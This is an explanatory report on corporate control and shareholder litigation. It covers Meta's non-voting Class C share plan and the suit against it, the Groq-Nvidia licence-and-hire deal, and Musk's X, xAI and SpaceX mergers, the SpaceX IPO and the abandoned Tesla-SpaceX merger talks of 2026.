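Zuckerberg returned to non-voting stock when California proposed a wealth tax that might cost him $12 billion (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). In August 2026 he asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package. The special committee called this "excessive" and offered a dividend that Meta would pay only if the tax passed (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

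They settled on a dividend of one Class C share for each existing share. All shareholders would receive the same dividend, so nobody's economic stake would change on the day. Afterwards, under the agreement described in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), Zuckerberg could sell 20% of his Class C shares freely. The other 80% are "stapled", meaning that for each one he sells, he must also sell a voting share or convert a Class B share into Class A.

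At first, the stapling limits how many Class C shares Zuckerberg can sell without losing votes. If he sold all the stapled shares at once and converted the same number of Class B shares, his share of the votes would fall to about 30%. But each quarter the agreement releases 2.5% of his original Class C shares from the restriction, as long as he stays in a full-time leadership role. After eight years, he could sell all of them without losing any votes.

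The next table compares the proposals using his current 13.4% stake for each, and assuming that the shares in the 2016 plan and in his August request could have been sold freely.

| Proposal | Class C shares for each existing share | Part of his stake he could sell without losing votes | What he would still own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 plan | 2 | 67% | 4.5% of Meta |
| Zuckerberg's request, August 2026 | 20 | 95% | 0.6% |
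| October 2026 plan, at the start | 1 | 10% | 12.1% |
| October 2026 plan, after eight years | 1 | 50% | 6.7% |

Meta could also pay further Class C dividends if its share price reached targets the company calls "extraordinary", so Zuckerberg might eventually be able to sell more than half of his stake.

These sales would weaken his reason to be careful with Meta's money. Today, a failed $10 billion AI project would cost him about $1.3 billion through his shares. If he owned 6.7% of Meta, it would cost him $670 million, and the other shareholders still could not remove him.

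In its *Schedule 14C* (2026), Meta says it wants stock that it can use to raise capital, pay employees and buy companies without diluting existing votes. It also says that Zuckerberg's large shareholding already gives him enough incentive, so it does not need to pay him cash or grant him new awards.

Meta needs capital, but raising it did not threaten Zuckerberg's voting majority. Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in voting stock before he fell below half of the votes. Meta planned to raise $97.5 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元* (2026). At the early December price of about $573 a share, raising that amount with voting stock would take 170 million new Class A shares and reduce his share of the votes from 60.6% to about 59%. Selling Class B shares to cover a $12 billion tax bill would have a similar effect. If both happened, he would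 still have about 57%. The plan to issue nonvoting shares would mainly help him keep control over the following decades while he sells stock and gives it away.

### The committee and the lawsuit

Meta's board approved the plan on October 19, 2026. The next day, Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, approved it by written consent. Delaware law required no other shareholder approval, and Meta told its shareholders it would not hold a meeting.

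Two pension funds of a steamfitters' union and two individuals filed a class action on October 27 against Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors. They argue that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any new voting shares and to leave California. They say the threat to leave was empty because the tax would apply to people who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. They also say the Class C shares he could sell at once are worth about $23.8 billion.

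Only Zuckerberg has control to preserve, so Meta cannot fully answer the objection by saying that every shareholder would receive the same dividend. In *IRA Trust v. Crane* (2017), the Court of Chancery treated a similar issuance of low-vote shares as a conflicted deal, even though all shareholders received them equally. It dismissed the case because an independent committee and the minority shareholders had both approved the deal.

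Meta's minority shareholders did not vote. Under a 2025 change to Delaware law, a committee's approval alone can protect such a deal, so the case depends heavily on the committee's three members: Robert Kimmitt, a former ambassador; Charlie Songhurst, a former Microsoft executive; and Tony Xu, who runs the delivery company DoorDash. Xu disclosed a personal friendship with Zuckerberg but said it would not affect his judgement. The plaintiffs say he also gave at least $2 million to a campaign against the tax. Disqualifying him would probably not remove the protection, because the committee was unanimous and approval under the new law depends on the votes of its disinterested members.

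The plaintiffs may do better to argue that the committee never felt free to refuse. Three days before Meta's board acted, the same court stopped the internet company Cloudflare from carrying out a plan to preserve its two founders' control. The judge found a reasonable chance that Cloudflare's special committee had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. The finding was preliminary, and the court later let Cloudflare seek an immediate appeal.

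Meta's committee reduced Zuckerberg's request from 20 shares to one, and at one point its members discussed resigning. Those facts suggest hard bargaining, which the directors who approved Musk's 2018 pay could not show. They could equally suggest that Meta's directors were under so much pressure that they saw quitting as their only way to say no. The committee's notes and messages will matter more than the final terms.

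On November 4 the court set a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan before it took effect on January 19, 2027. It refused Meta's request for a full trial before then, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. Meta then agreed to issue no Class C shares until the court rules, and Zuckerberg waived the deadline for paying the dividend, according to 中财网's *Meta无投票权股息计划突遭暂停 诉讼或拖累AI资本运作* (2026). The trial is due in April 2027. Dobler (2026), in *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*, notes that the new charter will still take effect in January, so Class C will exist without any issued shares.

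### Buying a start-up's technology and staff without the company

Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide Meta's shareholder votes. A start-up can avoid a shareholder vote by selling its technology and letting the buyer hire its staff, without selling the company. In a well-known 2024 deal of this kind, Microsoft paid the AI developer Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence, and hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

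In an ordinary Delaware merger, the board and the holders of a majority of the shares must approve. Shareholders who object can often seek appraisal, a court valuation of their shares. A licence-and-hire deal works differently:

1. The buyer pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can still use the technology itself.
2. The buyer offers jobs to the founders and engineers, who are free to resign.
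3. The start-up keeps its name, patents and remaining staff, and can distribute the fee to its shareholders.

Because no companies merge, the rules on merger votes and appraisal do not apply. The buyer may also avoid the delay of an antitrust review. Delaware courts generally respect the legal form a board chooses. In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics* (1963), the state's Supreme Court refused appraisal to a shareholder whose company had sold all its assets for the buyer's stock and then dissolved, although the result was the same as a merger.

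Shareholders have a better argument for a vote, because Delaware also requires one when a company sells "substantially all" of its assets. Courts apply this test strictly, asking whether the assets are vital to the business and whether selling them would substantially affect the company's purpose. In 2004, the Court of Chancery let the newspaper group Hollinger sell Britain's *Telegraph* titles without a vote, though they made up roughly half of its value. A non-exclusive licence is even harder to treat as such a sale, because the company still owns what it licensed. But a chip design may be worth little to a company once its designers have left.

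### The complaint against Groq's board

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained AI models. In December 2025 it signed a non-exclusive licence with Nvidia in a deal worth about $20 billion. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and 150 to 200 engineers moved to Nvidia, according to *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실* (권, 2026).

Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, who had left Groq before the Nvidia deal, sued in the Court of Chancery in October 2026. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* lists the defendants as Groq's directors and a former officer. 권 reports that the plaintiffs are also suing Nvidia.

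The plaintiffs argue that the directors had serious conflicts of interest, held no shareholder vote and did not properly try to get the best price. They say ordinary shareholders lost billions of dollars and were left with only a shell. Downing (2026) points out in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* that Groq now plans to use Nvidia equipment based on Groq's own technology, which helps the plaintiffs' case.

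They also object to how Nvidia divided its payment. It paid Groq $17 billion for the licence and gave about $3 billion in restricted Nvidia stock to the people it hired, according to 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026). The fee counted as taxable income for Groq, whereas in a typical purchase of the whole company, Groq itself would have owed no tax on the price. At the federal rate of 21%, the difference could be large:

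| | Purchase of all the shares for $20 billion | Licence and hiring, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia stock for departing staff | none | $3 billion |
| Groq's federal tax on the payment | none | up to $3.6 billion |
| Left for shareholders, before their own taxes | $20 billion | at least $13.4 billion |

Groq's earlier losses probably reduced the tax, and state taxes would add to it. The left-hand column also favors the plaintiffs, because a buyer of the whole company would normally set aside some money to keep its engineers. The buyer might also have offered less, or nothing, if it expected regulators to block a merger. The US Justice Department is reportedly investigating whether the deal Nvidia chose avoided merger review and reduced competition.

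Groq says the suit has no basis and that the deal brought substantial value to the company, its investors and its employees. The price supports the claim about value, since investors had valued Groq at only $6.9 billion in September 2025. But a high price does not show that the proceeds were divided fairly. If the directors or executives who negotiated the deal also received some of the $3 billion, they had a personal reason to prefer stock for departing staff to a larger fee for everyone.

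Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) that a board selling control of a company must seek the best price reasonably available. The plaintiffs will want the court to treat the Nvidia deal as such a sale. Groq can answer that it remains an independent company under the same owners. If the court agrees, the plaintiffs will depend more on proving the directors' conflicts of interest.

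Rubin and Serebrin may also have to show that the claims are theirs to bring. A complaint that Groq licensed its technology too cheaply looks derivative, while a complaint about a missing vote is direct. Law360 calls them former stockholders, but 金融界 reports that they still hold shares. If they have sold all their shares, they will probably lose the right to sue on Groq's behalf.

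## From X to xAI to SpaceX and the proposed Tesla merger, 2025 to December 2026

Groq's board could argue that its licence deal needed no shareholder vote because the deal involved no merger. Musk had no reason to fear a vote when xAI bought X and SpaceX then bought xAI, because he controlled all three companies and none of them had public shareholders. Tesla has public shareholders, and shareholders other than Musk hold about four-fifths of its votes. Special committees at Tesla and SpaceX negotiated a merger in the autumn of 2026 but gave up on December 7 because they could not agree on terms, including the price.

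### Two mergers and an investment

Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X and sold it to xAI in 2025 for xAI shares. *All in the Family* (Davis, 2026), a presentation for the valuation firm Mercer Capital, lists the valuations behind that deal and the deals that followed.

| Date | Deal | Values | State of incorporation | Musk's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | xAI bought X for shares | xAI $80 billion; X $32 billion, after $12 billion of debt | Nevada (both) | Controlled both |
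| January 2026 | Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI | xAI $250 billion, including $20 billion raised that month | Texas (Tesla), Nevada (xAI) | Ran Tesla, controlled xAI |
| February 2026 | SpaceX bought xAI for shares | SpaceX $1 trillion; xAI $250 billion | Texas (SpaceX), Nevada (xAI) | Controlled both |

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a June 2026 version of its prospectus, accounts for both mergers as deals between "entities under common control". Accountants generally use that label when one person holds more than half of the votes in each company. Musk could therefore have won an ordinary shareholder vote on his own on both sides of each merger.

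The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability, reports that two Nevada companies, both with Musk as majority shareholder, were formed on January 21, 2026 to carry out SpaceX's purchase of xAI. Running approvals through Nevada companies might reduce the risk of a suit, because Nevada law protects controlling shareholders. But the law of the state where a company is incorporated normally governs its directors' duties, and SpaceX has been incorporated in Texas since February 2024. Texas law would therefore apply if SpaceX's shareholders claimed that its directors had overpaid for xAI.

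If SpaceX and xAI had been listed, investors would have expected independent committees, outside valuations and a full account of how the boards reached the price. Because both companies were private, they could settle the terms and close the deal before informing their investors. The D&O Diary argues that this only postponed scrutiny until SpaceX's public offering.

Tesla was the only buyer in the table that had public shareholders, and a company of its size does not ordinarily need shareholder approval to invest $2 billion. Tesla's shareholders had earlier failed to approve a proposal for the company to invest in xAI, according to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) and SpaceX merger would be Musk’s 4th billion-dollar self-deal*.

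Electrek argues that Musk raised his companies' valuations by having them buy one another. It estimates that X was worth $9 billion to $10 billion in October 2024, and calls the sale to xAI a bailout of the investors who had helped Musk buy Twitter. At the agreed values, xAI's earlier holders kept 71.4% of the combined company. If X's shares were really worth $10 billion and xAI's $80 billion, those holders lost $15.7 billion in the sale, because their stake in the combined company was worth $64.3 billion.

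Davis's figures include some evidence for the higher price. X raised $1 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. However, that round was a weak test of the whole company's value, because X sold only about 3% of its shares and did so in the same month as the merger. The merger also valued xAI at $80 billion, above the $60 billion valuation from its last fundraising in December 2024.

Inflated valuations may not hurt anyone in a merger paid in stock. If X and xAI had each been worth half their stated value, the same split would still have been fair. Investors who pay cash are at greater risk from a high valuation because they get fewer shares for their money. Tesla paid cash in January 2026, as did the investors who bought SpaceX's shares that June.

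### How SpaceX's shareholders could lose from buying xAI

SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in shares. According to The Next Web (2026), the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at about $250 billion, which gave xAI's shareholders 20% of the combined company and left SpaceX's earlier shareholders with 80%.

Suppose SpaceX was worth $1 trillion but xAI only $150 billion. The combined company would have been worth $1,150 billion and the earlier SpaceX holders' 80% share $920 billion, so they would have lost $80 billion to xAI's holders. If SpaceX was worth $1 trillion and xAI *w* billion dollars, SpaceX's earlier holders would have lost 0.8 × (250 − *w*) billion dollars.

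| What xAI was really worth | Combined company | The earlier SpaceX holders' 80% | Their gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350 billion | $1,350 billion | $1,080 billion | $80 billion gain |
| $250 billion | $1,250 billion | $1,000 billion | none |
| $150 billion | $1,150 billion | $920 billion | $80 billion loss |
| $50 billion | $1,050 billion | $840 billion | $160 billion loss |

SpaceX's results for 2025 show why some holders might have doubted the price. Its rocket and satellite businesses earned about $3.8 billion from operations. The AI business, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion and accounted for $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in capital spending. With the purchase, SpaceX's holders went from owning all of a profitable company to owning 80% of a loss-making one that needed far more money. A few weeks later, Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations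 up".

There is also evidence that xAI was worth a great deal. Investors had invested $20 billion in January at the same $250 billion valuation, although some may have expected SpaceX to buy the company. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX's AI data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the AI business's 2025 revenue. The contract is better evidence for the value of xAI's data centres than for that of its Grok models, since Anthropic is a competitor and wants the computers for its own models. Either side can also end the contract at 90 days' notice after the first three months.

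Tesla had an unrealized gain on its xAI investment. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in March that Tesla had government clearance to exchange its xAI holding for SpaceX shares. According to Morningstar's *What happens if Tesla and SpaceX merge?*, Tesla ended up with about 19 million shares, or roughly one for every $105 it had invested. At the June offering price of $135, they were worth about $2.6 billion. A Tesla shareholder would struggle to show a loss on this investment, whatever the merits of the separate claim that xAI should have belonged to Tesla from the start.

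SpaceX's earlier shareholders were also richer by June than in February. Their gain does not show that they paid a fair price for xAI, because SpaceX's value might have risen even more without it.

### Musk's gain or loss

If SpaceX overpaid for xAI, Musk came out ahead only if he owned a larger fraction of xAI than of SpaceX.

SpaceX's prospectus gives a way to estimate the effect. Musk held about 4.77 billion of SpaceX's 11.22 billion shares before the offering, or 42.5%, excluding options and restricted shares he had yet to earn. Ignoring small changes between February and June, that stake must equal 80% of his old fraction of SpaceX plus 20% of his old fraction of xAI, so each possible stake in xAI implies a particular stake in SpaceX. The next table assumes that xAI was really worth $150 billion.

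| Musk's stake in xAI | Implied stake in SpaceX | Gain through xAI | Loss through SpaceX | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.6% | $24.0 billion | $36.5 billion | $12.5 billion loss |
| 42.5% | 42.5% | $34.0 billion | $34.0 billion | none |
| 50% | 40.6% | $40.0 billion | $32.5 billion | $7.5 billion gain |
| 60% | 38.1% | $48.0 billion | $30.5 billion | $17.5 billion gain |

Musk's majority of xAI's votes makes the lower rows more plausible, but his share of the votes can differ from his economic stake. Even with a 60% stake in xAI, he would have gained, on net, less than a quarter of the $80 billion that moved from SpaceX's shareholders to xAI's. An outside investor with 1% of SpaceX and nothing in xAI would have lost $800 million.

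Some large investors also held shares in both companies. Davis names Fidelity and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and lists Google as a shareholder of SpaceX only. Investors with similar stakes in each would have had little reason to fight over the exchange ratio.

As in the SolarCity purchase, share values may not reflect Musk's main interest in the deal. xAI needed billions of dollars every quarter, and SpaceX had a profitable satellite business and was about to raise money from public investors. The merger gave xAI access to both sources of money without reducing Musk's control.

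### The public offering of June 2026

SpaceX priced its initial public offering at $135 a share for 555.6 million Class A shares, which began trading on June 12 (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Fortune (2026) calculated that this price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. SpaceX later announced that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy another 83.3 million shares, bringing the total raised to $86.25 billion before fees.

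Investors in the offering supplied more than half of all the money ever paid to SpaceX for its shares and received about 5% of the company. The prospectus lists "dilution" of about $127 a share for them, but this is the accounting difference between the offering price and the book value of SpaceX's tangible assets per share, not a loss.

Musk ended up with 82.3% of the votes. Estimates of 84% or 85% include options he had not yet exercised. The 82.3% includes the votes from 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which he can vote now but must still earn. One billion of them vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market values and on very large data centres away from Earth. Without the restricted shares, Musk would still have about 78% of the votes.

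Musk can keep control through many more share issues. In April 2026, for example, SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor, which makes AI coding software, for $60 billion in Class A shares, or about 444 million new shares at the offering price. Every existing holder's economic stake would shrink by about 3%, but Musk's share of the votes would fall only from 82.3% to 81.8%.

SpaceX's charter also lets Musk compete with the company. It gives up SpaceX's claim to certain business opportunities that come to him, some other directors or their affiliates. If he founded another AI company, SpaceX's shareholders would have much more trouble claiming it for SpaceX than Tesla's shareholders have had claiming xAI for Tesla.

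### Suing SpaceX

A shareholder who thinks SpaceX overpaid for xAI would probably have to bring a derivative suit, at least if Texas judges followed Delaware in treating dilution as harm to the company. SpaceX's bylaws require derivative plaintiffs to hold 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. The requirement applies to continuing a suit as well as starting one, so SpaceX could try to use it against a case filed before the offering. According to the prospectus, a federal district court has enforced a similar rule at another Texas company.

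Investors who bought in June face a further obstacle because they did not own shares when SpaceX bought xAI. They are more likely to sue over the prospectus. Federal law lets buyers sue if a prospectus is misleading on an important point, and they usually do so in a class action.

SpaceX's bylaws forbid shareholders to bring class actions and deny them a jury. They also specify where a dispute must go:

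1. The shareholder must sue in the Texas Business Court.
2. If another court makes a final ruling that it will not transfer the case there, the dispute goes to arbitration.
3. If a court finally rules that it cannot compel arbitration, the case goes to the federal court in Houston.
4. If that court lacks jurisdiction, it goes to the state courts in Harris County, Texas.

Arbitration is therefore a fallback. A shareholder cannot choose it at the outset without the company's consent, and may first have to litigate an appeal over which court is proper.

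The ban on class actions matters most to small investors. If a misleading statement cost buyers $30 a share, someone with 100 shares would lose $3,000, too little to pay for the expert evidence needed to prove the claim. The buyers of all the shares in the offering would lose about $19 billion, enough to attract top lawyers if they could sue together. SpaceX warns that the cost of a small claim could exceed the possible recovery.

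The clauses may not survive a legal challenge. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives federal courts exclusive power over claims under it. SpaceX argues that shareholders can waive their right to a federal court and that the Texas Business Court may hear those claims, but acknowledges that this argument is untested. Lawyers told Law360, in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, that someone would certainly challenge the arrangement and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Putting the Business Court first lowers that risk, though thousands of separate lawsuits would be almost as impractical.

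### SOC's complaint about xAI

Four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to complain that SpaceX had left important facts about xAI out of its prospectus, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, and the prospectus mentioned neither their departure nor Musk's post about rebuilding the company. SOC also asked whether SpaceX had considered an impairment test, which checks whether assets have lost so much value that a company must write them down.

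SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors against buying them, so it asked the regulator to act rather than preparing its own suit. The complaint about the co-founders is the stronger one, because SpaceX had disclosed "changes in personnel" only in general terms, and the loss of most of a research company's founders could matter to a buyer. SpaceX could answer that the departures and Musk's post were already public.

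An impairment test would have revealed less about the deal than SOC suggests in its letter. Companies under common control generally combine their accounts at existing book values, so SpaceX did not record xAI as a $250 billion asset. The whole group had only $102 billion in assets on March 31, 2026. SpaceX could therefore have passed an impairment test even if it had paid far too much for xAI.

### The case for merging with Tesla

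By October 2026, Tesla and SpaceX had so many shared projects that Musk said a merger had "a lot of merit". They were planning a chip factory called Terafab with Intel, and developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to do office work on computers. In 2025, SpaceX bought $506 million of large batteries and $130 million of Cybertrucks from Tesla. Morningstar expects Tesla's cars and robots to use Grok to talk to people, and thinks robotaxis could connect through SpaceX's Starlink satellites.

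A single company could pool its engineers and research budgets. Musk could also move people and chips between projects without provoking another suit like the one over xAI, because the merger would remove the separate shareholders who might object.

Morningstar sees a solid business case for a merger but doubts that one is necessary, because joint ventures and ordinary supply contracts could achieve many of the same results. It also expects SpaceX to issue more shares to pay for its plans, which would dilute Tesla's shareholders after a merger. Regulators might object, since SpaceX works for the US military and Tesla has large operations in China.

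Tiarsmith (2026), in *SpaceX Deal Is "The Only Way To Bail Out Tesla Shareholders"*, reports the opposite worry from the research firm New Constructs, which thought Tesla's shareholders needed rescuing. If so, SpaceX's shareholders risked overpaying.

### How to divide the merged company

In a merger paid in stock, the two committees had to decide what fraction of the combined company Tesla's shareholders would receive. At the estimated combined value of $3.4 trillion, each percentage point was worth $34 billion. Estimates made around the time of SpaceX's offering show how far apart reasonable people could be:

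| Basis for the split | Tesla holders' share |
|---|---|
| Cash minus debt, after SpaceX's offering (Davis) | 30% |
| Market values, with SpaceX at $2 trillion (Davis) | 45% |
| Morningstar's estimates of fair value | 66% |
| Earnings before interest, tax and depreciation (Davis) | 74% |
| Revenue (Davis) | 84% |

Morningstar thought Tesla's shareholders might accept a share of between 50% and 66% in a merger. It valued SpaceX at $63 a share, less than half the offering price, and doubted that SpaceX's new shareholders would agree to such a discount. The difference between a 45% and a 66% share was worth about $700 billion.

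Musk had a clearer personal interest in the proposed Tesla merger than in the xAI deal. Davis puts Musk's economic stake at about 25% of Tesla and 48% of SpaceX, counting options and unearned shares. If the exchange ratio moved $100 billion from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's, Musk would lose $25 billion on his Tesla stake and gain $48 billion on his SpaceX stake, a net gain of $23 billion.

Tesla's other shareholders would also have lost most of their voting power. If SpaceX had issued enough Class A shares to give Tesla's holders half of the combined company, Musk's share of the votes would have fallen only to about 72%, because each new share would have carried one vote. Davis estimates 54.7%, but he weights each side's votes by its economic share, which would have required giving Tesla's holders shares with several votes each. With ordinary Class A shares, Tesla's other shareholders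 would have owned about 40% of the merged company and cast about 14% of its votes. Musk could still have chosen most of the board through his Class B shares.

### The committees and the votes

The SpaceX and Tesla boards both formed special committees in October 2026. SpaceX told its committee to evaluate a combination, while Tesla described its committee's task as "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Robyn Denholm, who had led the SolarCity negotiations, led Tesla's committee. Musk called himself a "conflicted party" and sat on neither committee.

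The committees gave Tesla's shareholders a protection they had lacked in the SolarCity deal. This protection mattered more in Texas, where a shareholder who later challenged the merger would have had to prove fraud or similar misconduct. But Denholm's committee was bargaining with a company that could not complete the deal without Musk. Nasdaq rules normally require a buyer to hold a shareholder vote before issuing new shares equal to at least 20% of its stock, and Musk alone could decide that vote at SpaceX.

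He could not do so at Tesla. The merger needed the support of more than half of all outstanding shares, so unvoted shares would count against it. Musk called this "quite a high hurdle" (Chittum, 2026, *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk*). The merger needed at least 1.98 billion votes in favour. At the 73.6% turnout of the 2025 vote on Tesla's rules, that would have been about 68% of the votes cast.

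A majority of outstanding shares ordinarily includes those of a shareholder with a conflict of interest. Musk had roughly 20% of Tesla's votes, so the effect of counting them would have been large:

| Condition | Support needed from Tesla's other shares |
|---|---|
| Majority of all shares, with Musk's votes in favour | About 38% |
| Majority of the other shares | 50% |
| 1.98 billion votes, without counting Musk's | About 63% |

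Tesla's committee could have demanded that the deal also require approval by a majority of the shares Musk did not own. That would have kept him from helping to approve a merger in which he had more at stake in the other company.

The committees would also have had to deal with Musk's unfinished Tesla pay award, which depends partly on Tesla's market value. Once investors had exchanged their Tesla shares for SpaceX shares, Tesla would no longer have had its own market value. The companies could have set new targets, cancelled the award or treated part of it as earned. Generous terms might have given Musk billions of dollars without changing the exchange ratio.

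### The end of the talks

By late November, investors had begun to expect a deal, when The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX and Tesla could agree on one by the end of the year, according to Pritchard's *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (2026). Tesla shareholders re-elected Denholm at the annual meeting on December 3, but the companies had still not agreed on terms, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Denholm said she could not guarantee that they would.

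Four days later, both companies announced that the talks had failed. Tesla said valuation was one of the disagreements, and SpaceX said they had been "unable to reach agreement on price and other terms". Both committees dissolved, and Tesla ended its advisers' engagements. Tesla's shares fell 8.7%, according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026).

The fall suggests that many Tesla investors had expected to gain from the merger, perhaps through a premium over the market price. Nejat Seyhun, a finance professor at the University of Michigan, had told Chittum that shareholders would probably not resist a deal with a premium of 20% to 40%. The fall is harder to reconcile with the fear that Musk would acquire Tesla cheaply, although investors may have trusted Denholm's committee to prevent that.

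The two committees failed to deliver a deal that Musk had publicly favoured, but this does not show that Tesla's directors resisted him. SpaceX's committee may have been the one that refused to pay more, and because Musk owned a larger stake in SpaceX than in Tesla, he would have borne much of the cost of a high price for Tesla.

Musk's conflict of interest remains while he runs both Tesla and SpaceX. In June, the companies had not yet settled the financial terms of Macrohard and Terafab or decided who would own the resulting technology. If those projects go ahead, the two companies will have to negotiate over them separately, in contracts too small to require the shareholder vote that a merger would have needed.
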